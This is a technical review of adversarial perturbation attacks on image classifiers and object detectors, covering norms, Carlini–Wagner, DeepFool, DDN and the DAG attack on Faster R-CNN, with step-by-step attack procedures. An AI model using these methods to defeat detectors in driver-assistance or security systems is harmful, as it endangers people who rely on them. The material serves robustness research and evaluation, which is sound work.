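# Universal and optimisation-based adversarial perturbations against object detectors in images and video

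## What an object detector outputs and how the size of a perturbation is measured

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image, or one frame of a video, and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "person" or "car". Driver-assistance systems, security cameras and robots use detectors to locate objects around them. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the image, calculated to make the network's output wrong. In the usual notation, x is the clean image, δ (delta) is the array of pixel changes, and the detector receives x + δ. Researchers first studied these perturbations on image classifiers, which give a whole picture one label, and later extended the methods to detectors. This extension is not simple, because a detector makes thousands of predictions about an image, while a classifier makes only one.

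### From candidate boxes to detections

YOLOv3 is a convenient example because attack papers often test it. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) describes a network that lays three grids of different fineness over the image and proposes three boxes in every grid cell. For an image of 416×416 pixels, the grids measure 13×13, 26×26 and 52×52 cells, which gives 10,647 candidate boxes (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019, *Daedalus*). Each candidate consists of four numbers for the position and size of the box, one confidence score (also called objectness) for how likely the box is to contain any object, and one probability for each class of object the network can detect. With the 80 classes of COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, that is 85 numbers per box and about 900,000 per image.

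Papers in this literature use the word "confidence" differently. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, use it for objectness alone. Wang and colleagues use "box confidence" for objectness multiplied by the highest class probability, and this product determines which boxes are kept. Some detectors have no separate objectness output, so the class probability also indicates whether an object is present.

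Most candidates sit on empty background, and many of the rest crowd around the same few objects. The detector first drops every candidate that scores below a threshold. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the duplicates, using a measure of overlap called intersection over union (IoU): the area two boxes share, divided by the area they cover between them. Take two boxes of 100×100 pixels, one shifted sideways by half its width. They share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000, so their IoU is one third. NMS works through one class at a time:

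1. Sort the remaining boxes by score and keep the highest.
2. Delete every other box whose IoU with the kept box reaches a set threshold.
3. Repeat with whatever is left until no boxes remain.

These are fixed rules without a gradient, so an attacker cannot use gradient-based optimisation on NMS directly. Attackers can instead change the scores and box dimensions that NMS takes as input.

NMS is no longer universal. Detectors built on transformers, such as DETR, predict a set of objects directly, without NMS. Most detectors built on convolutional networks still rely on it, according to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). YOLO26 itself supports both methods. By default it outputs at most 300 detections without NMS, but it can instead output 8,400 candidates that are then filtered with NMS, which is slightly more accurate. Whether a detector is vulnerable to an attack that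 exploits NMS can therefore depend on a setting the operator chose.

The YOLO family and SSD, another common target, are one-stage detectors, which predict boxes and classes together in a single pass. Two-stage detectors first propose boxes that may contain objects, then classify them. In *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), a small network slides over the image's feature map (the grid of intermediate values that earlier layers compute) and scores nine reference boxes at each position for objectness, meaning how likely the box is to contain an object of any class. A typical feature map has about 2,400 positions, which gives about 21,600 reference boxes. The best few hundred, called proposals, go to a second network, which assigns classes and adjusts the edges. Ren and colleagues reported their accuracy with 300 proposals. An attacker can target either stage, and corrupting the proposals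 also corrupts the second stage's results.

Testers grade a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes drawn by people. A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a drawn box reaches a threshold, traditionally 0.5. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. For each class, testers add detections one at a time, from most to least confident, and plot precision against recall. Average precision (AP) summarises the resulting curve as one number. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) defines mean average precision (mAP) as the mean of AP over all classes.

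Papers calculate mAP in different ways. The COCO benchmark also averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is much stricter than using 0.5 alone. The largest YOLOv3 model scores 57.9% at a threshold of 0.5 and 33.0% on the COCO average. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, reserve the name mAP for an average over thresholds. A 20-point fall in mAP is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which thresholds it used. Redmon and Farhadi also complained that mAP depends only on how boxes are ranked within each class, and Wu and colleagues reject it altogether as a measure of attacks.

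### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

A classifier can only fail by giving the wrong label, but Chow, Liu and colleagues distinguished three ways to make a detector fail, and *LipSSD* (2026) still uses their names for them. A vanishing attack makes detected objects disappear, typically by pushing confidence scores below the threshold. A fabrication attack raises scores so that the detector reports objects that are not there. A mislabelling attack leaves the boxes in place and changes their classes. *LipSSD* adds a fourth aim, longer running time. As *Phantom Sponges* (2022) points out, a YOLO network produces the same number of candidates for every image of a given size, so the network's own computation hardly varies. An attacker can instead lengthen the running time by increasing the number of boxes that pass the score threshold and reach NMS.

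Success rates for these goals have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* defines the vanishing rate as the proportion of originally detected objects that no box covers after the attack, and the mislabelling rate as the proportion of those objects that take on the attacker's chosen label. It defines the fabrication rate as the proportion of images in which any false object appears, so an image with one false box counts as much as an image with a thousand.

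Attacks also differ in what the attacker has access to. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In practice, the attacks on detectors need the network's weights because they follow the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel value to make the output worse. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most submit images and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. White-box access is a strong assumption, but NIST studies it because it tests a system against the worst case.

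An attacker without access to the target model can compute a perturbation on a different model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Nguyen and colleagues classify transfer by what differs between the two models: the input resolution, the training data, the backbone (the part of the network that extracts features) or the whole detection algorithm. They also count reuse on a different image as transfer. It is better to treat that separately, because a perturbation may work on many images but only one model, or on many models but only one image.

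A perturbation that works on many images or frames is called universal, and one computed for a single image is image-specific. Universal perturbations suit attacks on live video because they are fast to apply. A camera running at 30 frames per second leaves about 33 milliseconds per frame, which is little time for repeated gradient steps, but adding a precomputed array to each frame takes almost no time. Once the array exists, the attacker no longer needs the model and does not need to know in advance what the camera will see. For these reasons, Wu and colleagues consider universal perturbations the more practical kind in robotics. They are also useful for testing. An image-specific perturbation may exploit a quirk of one picture, but an array that makes the detector fail on footage it was never computed on points to a weakness in the detector itself. Rerunning the array on new footage takes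 no more computation than ordinary inference.

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, call their universal attack black-box because at run time it only adds a stored perturbation. But they computed that perturbation by training against the victim detector, which makes the computation white-box under NIST's definition.

### Measuring the perturbation

A digital colour image normally stores three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. One step on this scale is called a grey level, even in a colour channel. Many researchers first divide the values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. The size of a perturbation is measured with a norm, a single number that summarises all the changes δ₁, δ₂, …, δₙ. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the three common norms as follows.

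- The L0 norm is the number of pixels that differ at all, by however much.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|.

A limit on the L-infinity norm allows every value in the image to change by a small amount, while a limit on L0 allows a few pixels to change completely. A limit on L2 allows many tiny changes or a few larger ones, but penalises large changes more heavily because it squares each change. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of the three norms matches human perception perfectly.

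They also wrongly describe the L2 distance as "root-mean-square". Their formula adds up the squares without dividing by the number of values, so the L2 norm grows with the size of the image even when the change to each value stays the same.

A 416×416 colour image has 416 × 416 × 3 = 519,168 values. If a perturbation changes every value by 8 grey levels, or 8/255 on the 0–1 scale, its L-infinity norm is 8/255 ≈ 0.031 and its L2 norm is √519,168 × 8/255 ≈ 22.6. The L2 norm alone does not distinguish between small changes spread across the image and large changes to a few values. For example, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1 could change every value by 1/√519,168 ≈ 0.0014, about a third of a grey level, which would be rounded away when the image was saved as an ordinary 8-bit file. A perturbation with the same norm could instead change about 1,000 values by 8 grey levels each, enough to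 cover a patch of roughly 18×18 pixels, or change a single value from 0 to 1.

The same sums for other image sizes show how quickly the L2 norm loses its meaning when it travels:

| Image | Number of values | L2 norm if every value changes by 8/255 | Change per value if an L2 norm of 1 is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28, grey | 784 | 0.88 | 9.1 grey levels |
| 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 1.7 | 4.6 grey levels |
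| 416×416, colour | 519,168 | 22.6 | 0.35 grey levels |
| 1920×1080, colour | 6,220,800 | 78.2 | 0.10 grey levels |

The top two rows are the sizes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the small-image datasets used in much of the work on classifiers. An L2 norm of 1 is a substantial change to images of those sizes but a very small one to a video frame, so L2 norms from images of different sizes cannot be compared directly. Dividing each norm by the square root of the number of values gives the root-mean-square change, which can be compared across sizes. The peak signal-to-noise ratio that some authors report is also based on the mean squared change.

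Differences in pixel scale can be just as misleading. On the 0–255 scale, the perturbation in the example has an L2 norm of about 5,764 instead of 22.6. L-infinity limits also depend on the scale, though not on image size. Chow and colleagues set a limit of 0.031, while *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026) lists strengths from 0.25 to 16, apparently in grey levels. If so, its strength of 8 is the same limit as Chow and colleagues' 0.031.

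### The smallest change or the most damage

An attacker who wants a small perturbation and a large effect has to give priority to one of them. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a comparison of attacks on classifiers, divide the methods accordingly:

- A minimum-norm attack minimises ‖δ‖ on condition that the network fails on x + δ.
- A fixed-budget attack maximises the network's error on x + δ on condition that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

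Here ‖δ‖ is the norm the attacker has chosen and ε (epsilon) is the budget. Both kinds must also keep every value of x + δ within the valid range for pixel values.

Fixed-budget attacks usually move in steps, and a step can overshoot the budget. Projection then brings the perturbation back within the limit. For an L-infinity limit, it clips each change to the interval from −ε to ε. For an L2 limit, it shrinks the whole array by a common factor so that the norm equals ε. Chow and colleagues take ten steps of 0.008 per value within a limit of 0.031, so four steps in one direction already exceed it. Their opening formula describes a search for the smallest perturbation, but they run every experiment at a fixed budget.

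A fixed-budget attack is usually scored by its success rate at ε. A minimum-norm attack is usually scored by the mean or median size of the perturbations it finds, where the median is the budget at which half the attacks succeed. Cinà and colleagues warn that these two scores cannot be compared directly. One cannot tell from an 80% success rate at 0.031 what the rate would be at 0.01, or from a median of 0.01 whether the hardest tenth of images need 0.02 or 0.2. A curve of success rate against budget shows both. A minimum-norm attack produces the whole curve in one run because it finds a smallest perturbation size for each image, and Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, prefer it as the more complete test for that reason.

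For a detector, "the network fails" also needs a definition. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but in a street scene with twelve cars, failure might mean that the detector misses one car, misses all twelve, or reports a thirteenth. The smallest perturbation will differ in each case, so a minimum-norm figure for a detector is hard to interpret without the stopping rule that defined failure. A fixed-budget attack doesn't need such a rule because it optimises a loss as far as the budget allows, which may be part of its appeal for work on detectors. Carlini and Wagner's attack is a minimum-norm attack designed for classifiers, where the stopping rule is clear.

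## The search for the smallest L2 change, 2013 to Carlini and Wagner

Research on adversarial perturbations of image classifiers began with a minimum-norm attack. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image x and a wrong label t and looked for the smallest change that makes the classifier output t:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ such that C(x + δ) = t and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

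Here C(x) is the label the classifier gives to x. This is a targeted attack, because the attacker chooses the label. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. All the attacks and results in this section concern classifiers.

### Penalties and linear steps

Gradient-based optimisation cannot handle the condition on the label directly, because the label stays the same under most small changes to the image and then switches abruptly, so it has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty and minimised c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t). The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to t, which falls as that probability rises. They searched for a suitable c and did the minimisation with a version of L-BFGS that keeps each pixel value within its range. L-BFGS is an optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from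 recent gradients. Because c multiplies the distance, the smallest perturbation should come from the largest c that still produces the label t, although they wrote that they looked for the smallest c that works.

This search would solve the original problem exactly if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima). Neural network losses are not convex, so the answer is approximate. The size of the perturbation it finds is an upper limit on the size of the smallest one, and a better attack may find a smaller perturbation.

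The perturbations were still small. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, root-mean-square changes of 0.058 and 0.065 per pixel on the 0–1 scale (L2 norms of about 1.6 and 1.8) reduced two small networks to 0% accuracy on their training images. Random noise roughly five times as large caused errors on only 5% and 4.3% of the images.

L-BFGS took seconds per image even on small networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, found a faster method by starting from a case with an exact answer. Suppose an image has only two pixel values and a classifier has only two classes. For each class the classifier computes a logit, the raw score that a function called softmax later turns into a probability. Let the gap between the logit of the correct class and that of the other class be

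gap(δ) = 10 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂

The label changes when the gap reaches zero. The weights w = (3, 4) give the direction in which the gap grows fastest, so the shortest way to zero runs in the opposite direction:

δ = −gap × w / ‖w‖² = −10 × (3, 4) / 25 = (−1.2, −1.6)

The length of this perturbation is √(1.44 + 2.56) = 2. Changing only the second pixel would take a change of −2.5. (The example ignores the pixel range. On a 0–1 scale, no value can change by more than 1.)

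A neural network's gradient gives a linear approximation of the network around any point. DeepFool computes this approximation at the current image, takes the shortest step to the estimated boundary, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary with every other class and steps towards the nearest. The steps tend to end exactly on a boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthened the final perturbation by 2% to push the image across.

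On one MNIST network, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image and L-BFGS took more than 4 seconds. DeepFool's perturbations averaged 20% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 25% for L-BFGS. On one CIFAR-10 network, the perturbations were almost the same size (2.3% and 2.4%), but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds and L-BFGS took more than 50. DeepFool's perturbations were also at least three times smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value by the same amount in a single step. That comparison favours DeepFool, because the sign method suits the L-infinity norm and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave it one step size per dataset, large enough to fool 90% of the images.

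DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. Its speed made it useful as a component of later universal attacks.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to the penalty and reworked each part of it. Their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where c now multiplies the loss. Wang and colleagues later used the same form against detectors in Daedalus.

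**The loss.** If Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i for the changed image x′, the loss is

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

The first part is the margin by which the strongest other class leads the target. With κ (kappa) = 0, the loss falls to zero when the target catches up and stays there, so it doesn't push the perturbation any further. A positive κ makes the search continue until the target leads by κ. In the two-pixel example, κ = 5 requires the margin to fall from 10 to −5, which takes a perturbation of (−1.8, −2.4), with a length of 3 instead of 2.

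A larger perturbation can be worthwhile when the attacker wants it to transfer to other networks. A minimum-norm perturbation ends just across the boundary of one network, and another network's boundary may lie slightly further away. Szegedy and colleagues had found that perturbations computed for one of two small MNIST networks fooled the other on only 6.6% of images in one direction and 20.3% in the other.

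While the gap in the example is positive, the attack minimises δ₁² + δ₂² + c(10 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂), where c is a constant. Setting the derivatives to zero gives δ = −(c/2) × (3, 4), which leaves a gap of 10 − 12.5c, so the smallest c that closes the gap is 0.8.

| c | Best δ | Length | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (−0.6, −0.8) | 1 | 5 |
| 0.8 | (−1.2, −1.6) | 2 | 0 |
| 1.6 | (−1.2, −1.6) | 2 | 0 |

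At c = 0.8, the penalty form gives the same answer as the exact formula. A larger c doesn't change the answer here, because the loss is flat beyond the boundary and moving further would only make the perturbation longer.

On a real network, a large c can make the search settle on a worse solution, because the first steps follow almost only the loss. When Carlini and Wagner varied c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger. They therefore use a form of binary search that lowers c after a success and raises it after a failure. The smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

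**The pixel range.** Carlini and Wagner considered three ways to keep x + δ within the valid range:

- Projected gradient descent clips the image after every step. Clipping can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, because it moves the image without their taking account of it.
- Clipped gradient descent leaves the variables free and clips the image only inside the loss. A variable that strays far outside the range then has no gradient from the loss to bring it back.
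- A change of variables writes each pixel value as xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(uᵢ) + 1) and optimises u. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so any u gives a valid pixel value.

Carlini and Wagner chose the change of variables, which works with any ordinary optimiser. They used Adam, which adapts the step size for each variable and converged much faster than the alternatives they tried. A small drawback of the substitution is that nearly black and nearly white pixels move slowly, because a pixel of value x changes with uᵢ at a rate of 2x(1 − x), which is 0.5 for mid-grey but only about 0.02 for a value of 0.01.

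**Starting points and rounding.** Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, so the attack also starts from several random points around the original image, no further away than the best adversarial example so far. It then rounds every pixel value to a whole grey level. If rounding undoes the attack, a greedy search changes one pixel value at a time until the attack works again, which it always did in the paper's tests. Earlier work had mostly ignored rounding, which has little effect when every value changes by 10% of the range but a large effect on perturbations as small as these.

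### Testing the losses

Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses, each with all three ways of handling the pixel range, on 1,000 MNIST instances. Each attack used 20 steps of binary search over c, with up to 10,000 Adam iterations per step. The best case targets the easiest wrong label for each image, the average case a random wrong label, and the worst case the hardest one. These are the mean L2 norms with the change of variables, with success rates below 100% in brackets. F is the vector of softmax probabilities.

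| Loss | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁: cross-entropy | 2.46 | 4.35 | 7.76 |
| f₂: margin between probabilities | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f₃: smoothed version of f₂ | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f₄: shortfall of Fₜ below 0.5 | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f₅: logarithm of Fₜ | 1.97 | 3.58 | 6.42 |
| f₆: margin between logits | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
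| f₇: smoothed version of f₆ | 1.96 | 3.53 | 6.20 |

The low worst-case figures for f₂ to f₄ are misleading because they average only the successful attacks, and most attacks using these losses failed. Among the losses that always succeeded, the margin between logits gave the smallest perturbations and cross-entropy the largest.

The method of keeping pixels in range mattered less. With the logit margin, projected gradient descent gave 1.95, 3.41 and 5.89, slightly better than the change of variables in two of the three cases. Clipped gradient descent was worse, at 2.18, 4.11 and 7.50.

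Carlini and Wagner attribute the poor result of cross-entropy to how much the steepness of the loss varies during the search. They moved in a straight line from clean images to their adversarial versions and found that the target's logit changes almost linearly along this line. Softmax turns this into an S-shaped probability curve, which is almost flat near the clean image and steep near the boundary. They measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, at the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example.

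No single c works both at the clean image and near the boundary. The search needs an enormous c to leave the clean image at all, but near the boundary the same c makes the loss far outweigh the distance, so the search moves quickly to the target label instead of finding the smallest change. f₄ has the same problem, and its average c was about a million. The logit margin changes at a roughly constant rate, so one value of c can balance loss and distance throughout the search.

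This explanation fits f₄ better than cross-entropy, because taking the logarithm of Fₜ undoes most of the flattening. The slope of −log Fₜ with respect to the target's logit is Fₜ − 1, which is close to −1 at the clean image, about as steep as the logit margin. Untargeted attacks that use the cross-entropy of the correct label do start flat, because that label's probability starts near 1.

The published formulas also contain errors. The cross-entropy formula has the wrong sign, and f₅ takes the logarithm of 2Fₜ − 2, which is never positive. If the intended formula was −log(2Fₜ), then f₅ is cross-entropy plus a constant, yet its results are close to those of the logit margin. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for the logit margin and against f₂ to f₄, but weaker evidence against cross-entropy, whose poor score may come from the implementation.

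### Results and defensive distillation

In their main evaluation, Carlini and Wagner report much smaller perturbations on MNIST than in the comparison of losses, so the table above is useful for ranking the losses and not for judging the finished attack. The main evaluation also covers CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack succeeded on every image, with these mean L2 norms:

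| Classifier | Easiest label | Random label | Hardest label | DeepFool (untargeted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| MNIST, distilled | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 | failed |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.92 | failed |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 0.91 |

DeepFool accepts any wrong label, so the fair comparison is with Carlini and Wagner's results for the easiest target label. Their perturbations were 1.6 times smaller than DeepFool's on MNIST, five times smaller on CIFAR-10 and nearly three times smaller on ImageNet. But their L2 attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

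The ImageNet classifier took images of 299×299 pixels, so a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.32, spread evenly, would change each value by only about 0.16 grey levels. Rounding to whole grey levels would erase such a change, so it needed care.

The rows marked "distilled" refer to defensive distillation, then one of the most promising defences. It trains a first network with its logits divided by a constant T, called the temperature, which makes the output probabilities less extreme. Those probabilities become the training labels for a second network of the same design, also trained at temperature T. After training, the second network runs at the normal temperature of 1. In the original tests on MNIST, the success rate of attacks fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

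The defence worked by disabling the attacks' gradients. Training at temperature T makes the network's logits about T times larger. At T = 100, their mean total size rose from 5.8 to 482. At normal temperature, softmax turns logits this large into a probability of almost exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, and the gradient becomes so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. L-BFGS and DeepFool then have no direction to follow. The adversarial examples still existed, and Carlini and Wagner's attack found them every time because it uses the logits from before softmax. L-BFGS also worked again once Carlini and Wagner gave it a better loss.

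Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value and that their L2 attack does only slightly worse against it. That is fair for MNIST, where the necessary perturbation grew by 12% to 25%, but on CIFAR-10 it roughly doubled. Even so, an L2 distance of 0.60 on a CIFAR-10 image is a root-mean-square change of less than three grey levels, so the distilled network was far from the near-immunity that the 0.5% success rate had suggested.

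### Faster minimum-norm attacks

The slowest part of the attack is the search for c, because each new value requires another full optimisation. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran the attack on MNIST and found that the best c varied between images from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, so no fixed value could replace the search.

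Their own attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), has no c. It keeps a current length ε for the perturbation and repeats four operations:

1. Take a step of fixed length along the gradient of the cross-entropy.
2. If the current image already fools the classifier, reduce ε by a small fraction γ. Otherwise, increase it by the same fraction.
3. Rescale the perturbation to length ε.
4. Clip the pixel values to their valid range.

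It returns the smallest perturbation that succeeded. It uses only the gradient's direction, so the changing steepness of cross-entropy no longer matters.

In the two-pixel example, the first step points in the right direction, so only the length remains to be found. Starting from ε = 1 with γ = 0.05, the length passes 2 after 15 increases, at about 2.08. It then moves back and forth across the boundary. Each pair of one decrease and one increase multiplies it by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the successful lengths fall slowly towards 2.

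Rony and colleagues' DDN attack reached L2 norms comparable to Carlini and Wagner's with about a hundredth of the iterations. In untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN gave better results in less than 10 minutes than Carlini and Wagner's attack did in more than 35 hours. This made DDN fast enough to use while training a classifier. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained with DDN kept 67.6% accuracy under attacks with an L2 budget of 0.5, compared with 56.1% for the leading defence of the time.

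The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) of Pintor (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, applies a similar idea to the L0, L1 and L-infinity norms as well as L2 (L1 is the sum of the absolute changes). As Mura and colleagues describe it, FMN starts with no limit on the perturbation so that it can search freely at first. It then alternates between tightening the limit while the attack succeeds and updating the perturbation within that limit. FMN clearly beat earlier attacks in perturbation size and speed for L0, L1 and L-infinity, but its L2 results were only comparable with the best existing ones.

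### The attack in recent benchmarks

Carlini and Wagner's attack still has a reputation as a demanding test. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) correctly describes it as generally more powerful and more computationally intensive than the fast gradient sign method, but that method takes only one step and is easy to outperform.

Cinà and colleagues made a stricter comparison of 102 implementations of 20 attacks. They allowed each implementation 2,000 passes through the classifier per image, counting each output or gradient computation as one pass. They scored each attack's "optimality" by comparing its curve of accuracy against perturbation size with the curve made from the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. An attack that matches the smallest perturbation on every image scores 100%.

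DDN ranked first in L2 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner's attack did not reach the top five, and its score depended heavily on which software library was used. These are the L2 optimality scores on five CIFAR-10 classifiers, in per cent. Adversarial training means training on perturbed images, and gradient obfuscation means a design that hides useful gradients.

| Implementation | Undefended | Certified defence | Adversarial training for unseen attacks | Gradient obfuscation | Adversarial training with data augmentation | Mean |
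|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, AdvLib | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner, Foolbox | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner, CleverHans | 95.5 | 44.0 | 95.2 | 61.2 | 95.5 | 78.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner, ART | 84.8 | 46.6 | 88.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner, TorchAttacks | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 84.4 | 64.8 |
| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |

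On the undefended classifier, three of the five versions come within about three points of DDN. The large gaps appear on defended classifiers and between libraries. Part of the difference arises because the ART version computes the gradients of the two logits separately, which takes two backward passes where one would do, so it completes fewer steps within the same budget. A paper that reports "the Carlini–Wagner attack" without naming the library and the number of steps therefore omits details that can change the result by tens of points.

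The budget also puts the attack at a disadvantage, because most implementations run 10,000 steps for each value of c by default, and Cinà and colleagues had to fit the whole search into 2,000 passes. Their ranking shows how well the attack does within that limit, but is little guide to what it finds with the 200,000 iterations of the original experiment. By contrast, the Foolbox version of DeepFool scored 67.2% on the undefended classifier but needed only about 160 passes.

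The most recent comparison omits Carlini and Wagner's attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combined minimum-norm attacks into sets and studied them on 30 classifiers, nearly all trained to resist attack. Their L2 candidates included DDN, FMN and four other attacks. An algorithm divided a budget of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes among the candidates, at each step adding whatever improved the result most per pass. It made these choices using 17 of the classifiers, and the resulting sets were tested on the other 13.

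In L2, the algorithm gave no passes to DDN or FMN. DDN ranked first among single attacks but was left out because a set benefits from attacks that succeed where the others fail. About three quarters of the largest budget went to PDGD and ALMA, two attacks that keep a penalty on the classification condition and adjust its weight during the search. They retain Carlini and Wagner's basic formulation but drop the slow outer search for the constant c.

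Scionis and colleagues compared their sets with AutoAttack, the standard group of four attacks for ranking robust classifiers, which tests a single budget. At AutoAttack's L2 budgets (0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet), even the smallest set found at least as many failures on all 13 test classifiers. With 12,000 passes, it lowered measured accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did, and on one ImageNet classifier from 20.3% to 15.5%. The choice of budget also affected which classifier looked best, and 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's L2 ranking as the budget varied. All the candidate attacks follow gradients, so tests with these sets may overstate the robustness of a classifier that hides its gradients, as the distilled networks did.

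## Optimisation attacks reach object detectors, 2017–2025

Carlini and Wagner's loss works on a single margin, between the target label and the highest-scoring other label, but a detector has no single margin to close. Suppose a photograph contains one car and YOLOv3 places three overlapping candidate boxes on it, with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. NMS normally keeps the first and deletes the others. If an attacker lowers only the top score, to 0.3, NMS keeps the box that scored 0.90 instead, and the detector still reports the car, perhaps a few pixels to one side. To hide the car, the perturbation has to change every box that covers it, including boxes that were not in the original output.

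Because non-maximum suppression (NMS) has no gradient, attackers alter the candidate detections that enter it. All the attacks in this section compute a separate perturbation for each image, using the weights of at least one detector.

### Dense Adversary Generation

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, treated detection as many classifications at once. Their method, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), attacks two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN as follows:

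1. Collect the proposals that overlap a real object with an IoU above 0.1 and give its class a score above 0.1. These are the targets.
2. Give each target a wrong label by reshuffling the classes at random, once per image, so that every dog might become a train.
3. Find the targets that the network still labels correctly.
4. For each of these, compute the gradient of the wrong label's logit minus the correct label's logit, and add the gradients together.
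5. Scale the sum so that its largest entry is 0.5 grey levels, and add it to the image.
6. Return to step 3, and stop when no target has its correct label or after 150 rounds.

If lₙ is the correct label of target tₙ, l′ₙ is the wrong one and Z is the logit, the loss that these steps reduce is

L = Σₙ [ Z(x + δ, tₙ)ₗₙ − Z(x + δ, tₙ)ₗ′ₙ ]

Each term in DAG's loss is a difference between logits, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack. DAG drops targets that the network already mislabels, which has the same effect as their floor at κ = 0 because the search stops optimising a term once it has succeeded. But DAG has no distance term or constant c. It limits the L-infinity norm of each step but, like DeepFool, sets no budget for the total perturbation.

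The choice of targets matters because the perturbation changes which boxes the proposal network proposes. An image with K pixels has on the order of K² possible boxes, and the proposal network normally passes on about 300. If DAG attacks only those 300, the network may propose different boxes on the perturbed image, and the detector may classify them correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore raised the proposal network's NMS threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 during the attack, which left about 3,000 proposals. With that many targets, almost any new box lies within a few pixels of one and is usually misclassified too.

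DAG cut the mAP of a VGG-based Faster R-CNN from 69.1% to 5.9% on the 4,952 test images of Pascal VOC 2007, a standard dataset with 20 object classes. On a version based on the smaller ZFNet, mAP fell from 58.7% to 3.6%. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the same perturbations, mAP fell by less than half a point, so the damage came from the pattern of the noise, not the amount.

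DAG needed only 41 to 47 rounds on average, and the root-mean-square change works out at 0.2 to 0.4 grey levels per pixel value. DAG doesn't round pixel values to whole grey levels. Rounding would erase many changes this small, so the published figures may overstate the attack's effectiveness.

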